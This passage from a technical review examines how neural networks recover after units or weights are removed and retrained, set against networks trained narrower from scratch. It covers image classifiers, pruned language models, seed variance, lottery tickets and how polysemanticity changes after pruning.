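The two lesions impair the network equally before retraining. Plaut attributes the difference in recovery to what the damaged connections do. When they refine meanings, relearning one word helps with others of similar meaning, because those words need similar refinements. Relearning doesn't carry over in this way when the connections map spelling to meaning, because words with similar spellings, such as "cat" and "cot", usually have unrelated meanings.

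The choice of retraining data also mattered in a second simulation with 100 artificial words. Retraining on atypical members of a category improved performance on untrained words more than retraining on typical members did. Retraining on typical words even made the network worse at untrained atypical words, a loss that an average over all the words would hide.

Practice can improve performance on unpractised items for two reasons. It may teach a rule that covers them, which an undamaged or new network could learn equally well, or it may restore old knowledge that the damage left partly intact. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* distinguishes these causes and finds that networks with hidden units can regain unpractised items even when there is no rule to learn. They regained more when retraining moved the weights further back towards their original values. Quick recovery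 may therefore mean that the function was never completely lost. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph (2005) later retrained a damaged model of word reading to study how patients improve in the months after an injury.

### Repairing an image classifier

Meyes and colleagues retrained VGG-19, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They set the weights of a quarter of the filters to zero in one convolutional layer at a time, using the two layers where ablation did the most harm. A filter is the set of weights that produces one feature map, so each filter counts as one unit. They then froze the layers before the damaged layer and trained the rest.

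After one epoch of retraining (one pass through the training images), top-5 accuracy was within one percentage point of its original value. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses. Further epochs added little, and accuracy never exceeded its original value. In one layer, the initial damage varied by up to 30 points depending on which filters were removed, but the network recovered about equally well each time, so Δ_ablate predicted Δ_retrain poorly in that layer.

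The researchers then alternated damage and training, zeroing a random quarter of one layer's filters in each round. The same filter could be chosen more than once, so it takes five or six rounds to zero the roughly 80% of filters they report. Even then, accuracy recovered to within four points of its original level, although the gap grew slightly as the damage accumulated.

These results are impressive but have several limits. One epoch of ImageNet is 1.2 million images, so the recovery took many training images. The 80% result comes from a single network, with no comparison to an intact network given the same extra training. Meyes and colleagues also don't mention a mask to keep the removed filters at zero, and they didn't freeze the damaged layer, so some of those filters may have started working again during training. In that case, fewer than 80% were missing at the end.

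Which units a network loses may not matter much if it can recover through retraining. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) reports that convolutional networks that had lost a random 25% to 50% of their filters performed as well after retraining as networks pruned by the best methods of the time. A follow-up, *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018), found random pruning comparable to other methods in the initial loss of accuracy, the speed of recovery and the amount of data needed. Le Cun and colleagues had found that the choice did matter before retraining, when deleting random weights did so much damage that they couldn't plot it on the same scale as other methods. But their network was tiny, and they removed single weights rather than whole filters.

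Good performance after retraining is weak evidence that the removed units were unimportant. A random half of the filters must include many that the network was using, so the remaining filters have to take over some of their functions, regardless of how this affects the number of features each one represents.

### Damage that retraining did not repair

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) report a case of lasting damage. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so removing one deletes a connection rather than a whole unit.

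One study took trained classifiers (LeNet-5, a small early network, and two much larger ResNets), ranked all the weights in each by absolute size and divided them into ten equal groups. It set one group at a time to zero, held it there with a mask and retrained the network for 20 epochs, compared with 50 in the original training. Accuracy recovered after the removal of any group except the largest 10% of weights. It sometimes exceeded its original level, which may only reflect the extra training.

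The size of the accuracy loss is unclear. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy stayed 10% to 20% below the baseline, but according to its results section, both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

Chen and colleagues then split the top 10% into narrower bands. In the ResNets, they traced the lasting damage to a band around the top 0.1%, and removing any of the other bands allowed almost full recovery. To compare groups, they defined the irreplaceability of group i as

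R_i = (r_max + ε − r_i) / Σⱼ (r_max + ε − r_j)

where r_i is the accuracy after removing group i and retraining, r_max is the highest of these accuracies, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scores add up to 1, so they measure each group's share of the total shortfall and not its size. In a test on charts of futures prices, accuracy was 50.0% without the largest weights and between 54.6% and 55.0% without any other group. The formula gives the largest weights an irreplaceability of 0.77 for a difference of five points. (The paper's own table lists 0.57, which doesn't follow from its accuracies.)

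The researchers acknowledge that lost capacity may partly explain why the network failed to recover. The number of weights removed can't be the whole explanation, since every group contains the same number. A ResNet with 90% of its connections should also do far better than chance when trained from new random weights. It seems more likely that something prevented the retraining from working.

Batch normalisation could be responsible. It multiplies each feature map by a learned scale, which normally starts at 1 and is much larger than most of the other weights. ResNet-50 has about 26,500 of these scales, roughly 0.1% of its parameters. If the ranking included them, removing that band would multiply most feature maps by zero, and the mask would keep those scales at zero however long training lasted. LeNet-5, the network that stayed above chance, has no batch normalisation in its standard form.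 This explanation is only a guess, because Chen and colleagues excluded biases from the ranking but it is unclear whether they also excluded the scales.

Before retraining, too, a weight's size was a poor predictor of its importance. Only slightly more than a quarter of the largest 10% of weights were among the 10% whose individual removal most affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about a tenth expected by chance.

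### Pruning and retraining specialised language models

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed hidden units in the usual sense. They used four Qwen2.5 models, two specialised in mathematics and two in writing code, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. For each feed-forward unit, they calculated

S = (μ_target − μ_distractor) / (σ + ε)

Here μ_target is the unit's average absolute activation on the model's speciality, μ_distractor is its average on reading questions and everyday dialogue, and σ is its standard deviation over all the prompts. The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring units, taking the same share from every layer, and then fine-tuned the model for two epochs on about 7,000 examples of its speciality. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights frozen.

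The table shows the percentage of test problems solved before and after fine-tuning:

| Units removed | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 5% | 93.3 → 93.1 | 82.5 → 82.6 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 47.6 → 48.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 → 92.6 | 82.1 → 82.2 | 79.3 → 82.3 | 45.1 → 50.6 |
| 15% | 89.2 → 90.3 | 76.5 → 78.7 | 74.4 → 82.9 | 38.4 → 51.2 |
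| 20% | 85.7 → 88.2 | 68.9 → 74.4 | 65.9 → 78.0 | 32.9 → 44.5 |
| 25% | 82.9 → 86.1 | 63.0 → 69.5 | 59.8 → 78.0 | 22.0 → 43.3 |
| 30% | 68.7 → 80.6 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 51.2 → 72.0 | 19.5 → 32.3 |
| 35% | 57.8 → 73.8 | 22.4 → 51.3 | 43.3 → 68.3 | 6.7 → 31.1 |

Siam and colleagues stress that heavily pruned models gain the most from fine-tuning, especially the small ones, but they divide each gain by the score before fine-tuning, which makes gains from very low scores look large. At 35% pruning, the small code model's relative gain is over 360%, while the large maths model's is 28%. Yet the two models regained almost the same share of the score they had lost to pruning, 43% and 44% respectively. The small maths model regained 47% and the large code model 59%.

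They also note that the small code model did better after losing 15% of its units than after losing 5%. The difference was four problems on a 164-problem test, which they ran once.

Oddly, fine-tuning recovered only two of the 25 problems that the model lost at 5% pruning, but 40 of those it lost at 35%. Fine-tuning itself may harm the model, perhaps because the training examples differ from the test problems. The researchers did not fine-tune an unpruned model, so their results cannot settle this. Removing 5% to 15% of the units has almost no effect after retraining if fine-tuning would also have lowered the intact model's score from 63% to about 50%, but it lowers the score by 12 to 14 points if the intact model would have stayed at 63%.

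With 30% of its units removed, the large maths model repeated itself endlessly instead of stopping on 99.7% of problems, often after it had already given the right answer. Fine-tuning reduced this to 22.8% of problems but restored less than half of the lost accuracy.

Siam and colleagues tried two other kinds of removal to test whether the scores identify specialised units. Deleting random units lowered accuracy on the speciality more than deleting low-scoring ones. Deleting the highest-scoring units lowered it far more, and all the models collapsed after losing about 10% of their units. In the 7B models that is about 54,000 units, which isn't comparable to the handful of critical neurons in other language models.

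The distractor tasks showed the opposite pattern. The researchers measured how closely the pruned model's dialogue and answers to reading questions resembled those of the intact model. Removing the low-scoring units changed these outputs the most, while removing the top 10% left them relatively stable. The two opposite patterns are good evidence that the tasks rely on partly separate sets of units. They don't show that the answers remained correct, because the measure is similarity to the intact model's output.

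The score also doesn't separate units cleanly, because it depends on the difference between a unit's two averages. If two units vary equally, one with averages of 0.5 on maths and 0.8 on the distractors gets the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4. The first probably matters more for maths, but pruning treats them alike, which may be why even selective removal eventually damages the speciality.

Siam and colleagues report recovery only for models that had lost their low-scoring units. The high-scoring units are necessary to the trained models, but no one has tested whether the remaining units could learn to replace them.

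## Training from scratch without the unit

An experimenter can also train a new network with one fewer unit in the layer. This measures the value of an extra unit of width, not the value of what a particular unit learned in an existing network.

### Why unit 57 has no counterpart

Suppose a hidden layer computes h = a(W₁x + b) and the network's output is W₂h. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, then for every input

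W₂Pᵀ · a(PW₁x + Pb) = W₂ · a(W₁x + b)

because the same activation function applies to each unit. Renumbering the units changes nothing as long as their weights move with them. A layer of 128 units has 128! equivalent orderings, which is more than 10²¹⁵. Before training, the weights of all the units are random draws from the same distribution, so only chance distinguishes unit 57 from unit 3. Averaged over many random starts, leaving out either must have the same effect. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, make a similar point about removing half of the feature maps in every layer: the architecture that remains is the same whichever maps those are.

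In a small example, a network must reproduce two independent inputs with mean zero, x₁ with variance 4 and x₂ with variance 1, through two linear units that carry one input each. Ablating the unit that carries x₁ raises the squared error by 4, and ablating the other raises it by 1. A new network trained with only one unit learns x₁, because that removes most of the error, and its loss is 1. Δ_scratch is therefore 1 whichever unit the experimenter meant to remove. The new network omits the function that reduces the error least, which may not be the one the ablated unit performed.

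Retraining gives a third result. Once the x₁ unit is removed, the gradient for the surviving unit is exactly zero, so gradient descent leaves the loss at 4. With a little random noise, the surviving unit would drift towards x₁ and the loss would fall to 1.

Perhaps researchers could match units between runs by what they respond to. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) tried this with independently trained networks and found only a few small groups of neurons that matched. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for individual neurons that activate on the same inputs in GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), the 2024 study found some, and they had consistent meanings. But a neuron that reappears in every run is a poor target for this experiment, since a slightly narrower layer would probably learn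 it again and drop something else.

Networks that start from the same initial weights can still reach different solutions. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) describes identical copies of a network that were trained on the same data in different orders. For every network except the smallest, trained on MNIST, the error rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, so the copies had not reached the same linearly connected minimum. To keep a new network from learning a particular function, an experimenter has to change the training, for example by penalising class-selective units, and not just the width.

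### Setting up a fair comparison

The experiment has two arms, one with n units in the layer and one with n − 1. Both should get the same data in the same order, the same number of training steps and the same learning rates.

To match the initial weights, the experimenter can draw weights for the wider network, delete one unit's weights and give the rest to the narrower network. Reusing the seed isn't enough, because software fills the weight matrices from one stream of random numbers, and changing the width shifts which number goes where. Even with copied weights, a slight mismatch remains, because standard methods scale the initial weights according to the number of inputs, and going from 128 inputs to 127 changes the proper scale by 0.4%.

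Training is too unstable for matched runs to differ only by the effect of the missing unit. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 twice, with one weight changed by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the data, one copy was 41.3% accurate and the other 30.9%. The gap had nearly closed by the end of training. Over many runs, however, one-bit changes caused nearly as much variation in final accuracy as all the other sources of randomness combined.

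Removing a unit is a far larger change than changing one bit. If ρ is the correlation between the accuracies of matched runs, matching multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − ρ. These results suggest that ρ is small, so matching would save few runs, but it is still worth doing because it takes almost no extra work.

### How many runs it takes

Let σ be the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds and δ the value of the unit. To detect δ at the 5% significance level with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding an effect that exists), each arm needs about

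n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·σ²/δ²

runs. If σ is 0.2 percentage points and the unit is worth 0.02, that comes to about 1,570 runs per arm, or 3,140 in all. With a single run per arm, the narrower network would come out ahead 47% of the time.

The figure for σ is realistic. Summers and Dinneen measured standard deviations between 0.21 and 0.26 points, depending on which random choices they varied. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths and found standard deviations of 0.19 points after 16 epochs and 0.15 after 64. Across the 500 seeds tested on the same dataset in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a standard deviation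 of 0.1 points over 50 seeds for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Spread between seeds (points) | Value of the unit (points) | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.02 | 2,650 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 1,570 |
| 0.15 | 0.02 | 880 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 390 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 63 |

A larger test set would greatly reduce the number of runs needed. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so 0.02 points is two images, and most of the spread between seeds comes from which images each network happens to get right. When Jordan split the test images in half, the best quarter of the fully trained networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimates that the variance in accuracy would be about 20 times smaller on an unlimited supply of similar images than on the test set. If that ratio held here, the experiment would need about 79 runs with unlimited test images, or about 230 with 100,000,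 instead of 1,570.

Another remedy is to remove more units. If ten units together add 0.2 points, 16 runs per arm are enough. Little is lost, because the units are interchangeable before training and the result is an average per unit anyway. But each additional unit usually adds less than the one before, so the average over ten may differ from what the last one adds.

### Starting afresh or keeping the old weights

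The closest published experiments come from pruning research. They remove many units or weights at once, then compare the retrained network with one of the same pruned architecture trained from scratch. The difference between the two is Δ_retrain minus Δ_scratch for the whole group, and researchers disagreed about its sign for several years.

In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) removed the feature maps whose filters had the smallest total absolute weight, then retrained the network for a quarter of the original number of epochs. Networks of the same shape as the pruned ones, trained from scratch, did worse than the retrained networks in all three comparisons. The researchers suggested that small networks may be hard to train.

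That explanation fits one of their own results badly. Their pruned ResNet-56 had only 13.7% fewer parameters than the intact network, which had an error of 6.96%, yet the new network's error was 8.69%. So modest a reduction should hardly make a network harder to train. Liu and colleagues later repeated the comparison on the same architectures, with five seeds each:

| Test error on CIFAR-10 (%) | VGG-16 | ResNet-56 | ResNet-110 |
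|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, retrained | 6.60 | 6.94 | 6.70 |
| Li and colleagues, new network | 6.88 | 8.69 | 7.06 |
| Liu and colleagues, retrained | 6.59 | 7.33 | 7.31 |
| Liu and colleagues, new, same epochs | 6.38 | 7.46 | 7.11 |
| Liu and colleagues, new, same computation | 6.22 | 6.95 | 6.40 |

In the last row, the small network was trained with as much computation as the large one had used. Each epoch takes less computation in the small network, so it trained for more epochs. With that budget, the new networks did better than the retrained ones in every column. Liu and colleagues suspect that earlier studies had trained their new networks with poorly chosen settings or too little computation. Li and colleagues also reported the best accuracy reached at any point during retraining, which favors the retrained networks.

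Retraining a pruned network can even work less well than training a new one. After Liu and colleagues removed 80% of the channels of another network, PreResNet-56, retraining brought it to 74.7% accuracy, while a new network of the same shape reached 88.7%. They suggest that inherited weights can trap a network in a bad minimum. But they retrained at the lowest learning rate of the original schedule and gave the new networks the full schedule, so the two differed in learning rate as well as in starting weights. For more lightly pruned networks, retraining four times as long, to match the new networks' training time, made no noticeable difference. These longer runs still used the low learning rate, so they didn't test whether a higher one would help.

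The same data give a rough estimate of how much one unit contributes to accuracy in a wide network. The pruned VGG-16 lacks 1,568 of the original's 4,224 feature maps. Trained from scratch for the same number of epochs, it reached 93.62% accuracy, against 93.63% for the full network. With five seeds each, that difference is uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points, so the missing maps contributed less than 0.0002 points each on average. Detecting an effect that small would take more than 15 million runs per arm. An assumed contribution of 0.02 points per unit is therefore generous for such a network, though most of the missing maps came from late layers that had more maps than they needed. In a layer of 20 units, like the one Meyes and colleagues studied, each unit could easily contribute more.

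### When the initial weights matter

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their values from before training, and trained the resulting sparse network, usually repeating the cycle several times. On MNIST, the sparse networks kept the original accuracy until only about 3% of the weights were left. When the same connections started from new random values instead, accuracy fell below the original once 21% of the weights were left. They call a sparse network that trains this well a winning ticket, because its connections happened to start with favourable values.

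The experiment removes individual weights rather than whole units. It is also not quite training from scratch, because the connections were chosen using a network already trained on the data.

Much of the disagreement comes down to the learning rate. Liu and colleagues removed 80% of the weights of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and compared the two kinds of starting weights:

| Initial learning rate | Original starting weights | New random weights |
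|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.92% | 89.71% |
| 0.1 | 91.83% | 91.69% |

The original weights helped only at the lower learning rate, and both networks did better at the higher one. With small steps, the final weights may stay closer to the initial ones, so good initial weights matter more. Frankle and Carbin had also failed to find winning tickets in their two larger networks at a learning rate of 0.1. Raising the rate gradually at the beginning of training fixed this in only one of them.

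The amount removed matters too. Frankle and Carbin confirmed that a VGG-19 can lose 80% of its weights and still train well from new random values. When they removed more, up to 98.5%, only the original starting values worked. They guess that a network with many more weights than it needs can train well from almost any starting values, while a very sparse one needs lucky ones.

When Liu and colleagues removed whole feature maps, the original starting weights gave no advantage at either learning rate. This result is the more relevant one for units, and it suggests that when a unit is left out, the initial weights of the others matter little, although the networks tested were far from minimal.

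*A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that several later pruning methods, including its own, beat training from new random weights, especially methods that adjust both the weights and the choice of what to remove during training.

### The same comparison in language models

The training budget is a larger problem for language models, because the parent model has already consumed so much text. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, pruned it by half in several ways and retrained the result on 50 billion more. They compared it with new models of the same shape that got either 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. These are the average accuracies on eight tests for the methods that remove whole components:

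| Pruning method | Pruned and retrained | New, 50 billion tokens | New, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth (whole layers) | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Minitron-width (hidden and feed-forward channels) | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | 65.9% | 58.4% | 65.3% |

With equal retraining data, models that inherited weights always outperformed new ones at this level of pruning, though their advantage almost vanished when the researchers removed 81% of the parameters. Xu and colleagues conclude that a new model catches up with this kind of pruning once it gets the full token budget, and that only removing single weights keeps an advantage. Their results are more mixed, since models pruned with FLAP and Sheared LLaMA still outperformed the new model. Of the four methods, FLAP is the closest to removing units. It cut the feed-forward units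 in each layer from 14,336 to 6,656 and the attention heads from 32 to 20, and left the residual stream at its full width.

The pruning route also used roughly 1.6 times as much computation as training a new model on 250 billion tokens, even with equal token counts, because the parent has almost twice as many parameters as the pruned model. Some of the remaining advantage may come from the extra computation.

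### Skills that fresh training doesn't find

A new network may perform badly because it is too small, or because training fails to find weights that would work. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) give an example of the second problem in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Their network receives a string of bits and must report whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Four control bits determine which bits count. Each control bit that is on adds its own set of four, so the network has to check four bits when one control bit is on and 16 when all four are.

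Forty networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, were trained on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Within two billion examples, 27 learned the combined task. Another 40 networks were trained only on the combined task, and none learned it.

Both groups had the same architecture, so width can't explain the difference. Michaud and colleagues suggest that with the simple tasks in the training data, the first layer learns to compute four partial answers, which the next layer then combines. Without those tasks, the network has to learn a rule about 16 bits all at once. They acknowledge that the task is contrived and that many narrow skills can be learned from narrow data. But the result shows that Δ_scratch can depend on the training data as much as on the number of units.

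In a related experiment, researchers tested whether two combined skills in one network use separate neurons. They removed the neurons that mattered least for one skill, then briefly retrained the network on that skill rather than training a new network from scratch. Even after pruning as heavily as the first skill allowed, they could often recover part of the other skill, so the skills shared neurons. The extent of the sharing varied greatly with the seed, and in some networks pruning for one skill reliably eliminated the other. Because the overlap between two skills depends partly on chance in the training run, a single trained network can't show how much they overlap in an architecture generally.

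Michaud and colleagues also compared three ways to make a small network for a narrow task, classifying even MNIST digits with at least 97% accuracy. They pruned and retrained a network with two layers of 1,200 units, trained new small networks, and tried distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. Pruning needed fewer examples for a given number of neurons. It also reliably produced networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons that met the target, which neither alternative could do. Networks that small can evidently do the task, but training them from random weights doesn't reliably reach the target accuracy.

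They got similar results when they pruned Llama-3.2-1B to predict Python code, although they call this finding tentative and did little to tune the training settings. The comparison assumes that the large model already exists, so it is closer to Xu and colleagues' test with 50 billion tokens than to the one with 250 billion. A new model given a larger share of the data might catch up. After moderate retraining, removing the components that seemed least important for Python worked no better than removing random ones. If a few neurons had held most of the model's ability to write Python, random removal should have done worse.

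### All three interventions on the same unit

No published study appears to have ablated a unit, retrained the network without it and also trained new networks one unit narrower. Meyes and colleagues ablated and retrained but trained no new networks. Chen and colleagues did the same with single weights, and they warn that their measures of importance are complementary, not interchangeable. Li and colleagues used all three interventions, but they measured the immediate damage one layer at a time and trained new networks only for the combination of layers they finally pruned. Xu and colleagues made all three measurements, but on very large groups, most of which mix feed-forward units with other components.

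The full experiment would be feasible in a layer of 20 units. A researcher could ablate each unit in turn, retrain the network after each removal and repeat this for many seeds, which would give 20 values of Δ_ablate and 20 of Δ_retrain per network. Training networks from scratch with 19 units would add only the average Δ_scratch, since that value doesn't correspond to any particular unit. If most Δ_retrain values were close to this average, retraining could usually restore performance to about the level of a network trained with 19 units from the start. A few values far above it would suggest that, in those cases, the remaining units could not take over the removed unit's role, even though a new network of the same size could learn to do without it.

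## How polysemanticity changes when units are removed and the network is retrained

A network that performs as well after losing units and retraining may have moved the lost features to the surviving units, or it may have learned to perform the task without them. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by accuracy alone, so they also have to look at the features.

It helps to count pairings of a unit with a feature it carries. If a layer has n units that carry p features each on average, and it represents F features that each appear in r units on average, then

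n·p = F·r

because both sides count the same pairings. Suppose 100 units carry four features each, which makes 400 pairings. These could be 400 features with one unit each, or 100 features with four units each. Now remove 50 units at random. In both layers, the survivors still carry about four features each. But the first layer has lost 200 features, and retraining must either squeeze them into the survivors, which raises p to eight, or leave them out. In the second layer, about 94 of the 100 features still have at least one unit, so there is little to restore.

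Whether removing units makes the others more polysemantic therefore depends on why they were polysemantic to begin with.

### Shortage, accident and redundancy

Elhage and colleagues attribute polysemanticity to a shortage of units, which removing units makes worse. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, use a standard bound that puts a number on this. When F is larger than n, the average squared overlap between pairs of feature directions (the squared cosine of the angle between them) is at least

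(F − n) / (n·(F − 1))

For three features and two units, the minimum is 1/4, and the earlier example with arrows 120 degrees apart reaches it. For 100 features, cutting the number of units from 80 to 40 raises the minimum sixfold, from 0.0025 to 0.015.

The bound counts only the features that the layer keeps. A shrinking layer may instead drop its least important features, as in the model of Scherlis and colleagues. A shortage of neurons should therefore lead to more sharing of neurons or to fewer features, so an experiment has to measure both.

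Polysemanticity can also arise by accident in a layer with plenty of units, as *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a paper by Lecomte and colleagues, argues. Their toy network has to reproduce features that occur one at a time, and a penalty on the size of the activations encourages it to use few units for each. Let w be the list of one feature's weights, one per unit. Ignoring the other features and some constant factors, gradient descent changes weight w_k at the rate

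(1 − ‖w‖²)·w_k − λ·sign(w_k)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term makes large weights grow faster than small ones, and the second shrinks them all by the same amount. The unit that happened to start with the largest weight therefore tends to end up with the whole feature.

In a layer of n units, two features have a 1/n probability of landing on the same unit. If they push its activation in opposite directions, the ReLU at the output removes the interference and both features stay. If they push it in the same direction, only one stays. About half of the collisions therefore last, which gives roughly F²/4n shared units for F features. With 256 features, that is 16 shared units in a layer of 1,024 and four in a layer of 4,096. The estimate assumes that two features never occur together. If they did, their opposite effects would cancel, and sharing would hurt performance.

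A narrower network trained from scratch should have more of these accidents, but removing units from a trained network and retraining it should hardly change polysemanticity. By the end of training, the penalty has driven a feature's weights to zero on every unit but one, and a weight of zero has a growth term of zero. If the experimenter removes that one unit, gradient descent has nothing to amplify, so the remaining units should keep the features they had. This prediction is for the toy network. In an ordinary network, small weights are rarely exactly zero, so retraining could amplify them.

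Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, offer a third explanation, protection against noise. They treat a layer as a communication channel with capacity C. Dropout erases a fraction q of the activations in each layer. Without redundancy, about C(1 − q)^k of the information gets through k such layers, whereas a network that corrects errors at each layer can preserve about C(1 − q). If dropout erases half of the activations in each of three layers, about one-eighth of the capacity remains without redundancy and about one-half with error correction.

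A layer needs fewer units for redundancy when some of them carry more than one feature. Suppose three units carry A, B and A + B. Any two of them are enough to recover both features, so the layer can lose any one unit. The same protection takes four monosemantic units, two for each feature. Networks trained with dropout should therefore be more polysemantic, and should have fewer features to move when they lose units. Removing a unit can raise or lower the average number of features per unit, even when the layer still carries both features. Losing the A + B unit lowers the average from 4/3 to 1, and losing the A unit raises it to 3/2.

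To test for redundancy, Marshall and Kirchner measured how the variance of a layer's activations is spread over its principal directions. In an image network, higher dropout generally concentrated the variance in fewer directions, which supports the claim about redundancy. But these variances, like feature capacity, stay the same when the layer's coordinates are rotated, so they can't show how many features a unit carries.

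All three explanations could apply to the same network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that to show that a layer holds more features than it has units, a researcher has to recover that many features from it.

### Pruning networks whose features are known

Plettscher's bachelor's thesis tests the effect of removal most directly, because Plettscher constructed the data and so knew every feature. The features were the activations of a random network's hidden units, and the targets were that network's two outputs. An encoder compressed the features into five or ten numbers, which were the input to the network under study. Every hidden layer of the network under study had at least as many units as there were features.

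Plettscher trained each network for 50 epochs, removed the hidden units with the smallest average absolute input weights, and retrained the network for another 50 epochs. The experiment tested a range of pruning ratios in two linear settings and four with ReLUs. Plettscher repeated it in each setting with a network trained with 50% dropout in every hidden layer.

Plettscher expected polysemanticity to rise, since fewer units would have to represent the same features. The table compares the average degree of polysemanticity in the intact networks and the most heavily pruned ones:

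| Setting | Features | Hidden units | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 1 | 32 | 160 | no significant change | small fall, no clear trend |
| Linear 2 | 64 | 384 | rise of over 5%, with large fluctuations | slight fall |
| ReLU 1 | 16 | 96 | no significant change | no significant change |
| ReLU 2 | 32 | 160 | fall of about 5% | fall of 11% |
| ReLU 3 | 64 | 384 | tends to be lower | no trend |
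| ReLU 4 | 128 | 768 | fall | fall |

Plettscher sees a clear trend in only five of the twelve series, all of them downward. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the five come from just three settings, and three trends would all point the same way by chance one time in four. The results are also noisy, and Plettscher reports no repeat runs. In the second linear setting, the score dropped by about 7% between pruning ratios of 0.16 and 0.18, more than the overall change in that series.

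It is also unclear whether the networks were ever short of units. A linear network with two outputs needs only two units per hidden layer, however many features underlie its input, so removing most of its 160 or 384 units does not necessarily create a shortage. In the second ReLU setting, the two targets are weighted sums of the 32 features, which a network can compute without any unit that isolates a feature.

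The input also limits how monosemantic the units can become. In the first linear setting, the input represents 32 features with only ten numbers, so each number almost certainly mixes many features, and no linear unit can fully separate them. If a unit's gradients on the 32 features were drawn at random from a normal distribution, its degree of polysemanticity would be about 11. Training lowered the degree of polysemanticity in this setting by only about 2%, which suggests that the units stayed roughly as mixed as they were with their random starting weights.

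### What 70% of a network means

In the second ReLU setting, the falls of 5% and 11% appeared after Plettscher had pruned more than 70% of the model's parameters. The network has 5,602 parameters, with 128 units in its first hidden layer and 32 in its second. If both layers lost the same share of units, removing about half of the units would eliminate 70% of the parameters.

But the ranking probably favored removing units from the second layer. PyTorch, the software Plettscher used, gives smaller starting weights to units with more inputs by default. These weights have an average absolute size of about 0.16 in the first layer, where each unit has ten inputs, and 0.04 in the second, where each has 128. If training didn't erase this difference, most of the second layer was removed first. Removing 30 of its 32 units is enough to eliminate 70% of the parameters, but leaves 130 of the network's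 160 hidden units.

Pruning can change the average number of features per unit even if the remaining units stay the same. Suppose eight units carry two features each and two units carry four each, for an average of 2.4. If the two units with four features have the smallest weights, pruning them lowers the average to 2.0, a fall of 17%, before any retraining. Plettscher measured polysemanticity after retraining but not between pruning and retraining, so the falls could come from which units were removed, from how the remaining units changed during retraining, or both.

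Extra training alone could also change the polysemanticity score. In the third ReLU setting, the score rose by about 6% during the original training without dropout and fell by about 19% with dropout. These changes are at least as large as most of those Plettscher found after pruning, and Plettscher's thesis describes no intact network trained for the same 50 additional epochs.

That 19% fall also fits poorly with the idea that dropout makes units more polysemantic. But in the second ReLU setting, polysemanticity rose during training both with and without dropout. Plettscher concludes that dropout mostly made the changes steeper without changing their direction. There was only one run of each kind, so neither result is strong evidence for or against Marshall and Kirchner's theory.

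### Did the weak features disappear?

Plettscher suggests that polysemanticity fell because pruning removed units with less relevant features, which the remaining units did not have to take over. Pruning may also have reduced overfitting and so led the network to represent mainly its most relevant features. This would fit the idea that a network short of units drops features instead of putting more of them in each unit.

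The thesis contains a measure that could test this. For each unit, divide the absolute gradient for a feature by the sum of the unit's absolute gradients for all features. This gives the feature's share of the unit. Add up a feature's shares over all units, cap the total at 1, and average over the features:

coverage = (1/F)·Σᵢ min(1, Σⱼ sᵢⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ is feature i's share of unit j. If pruning eliminated features, coverage should fall. Plettscher multiplied polysemanticity by coverage and plotted it again. A loss of features would have made the new curves fall more steeply than the old ones, but they looked much the same, so there is no sign that features disappeared.

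The test isn't very sensitive, though. In a network with 160 active units and 32 features, the shares add up to an average of five per feature, and anything above one counts as full coverage. A typical feature could lose four-fifths of its total share before the measure changed. A feature that makes up 1% of each of 100 units would also count as fully represented, although a later layer might be unable to read it out. Plettscher reports the loss only for the intact networks. If the pruned networks' loss rose sharply with the pruning ratio, dropped features would be a more plausible explanation.

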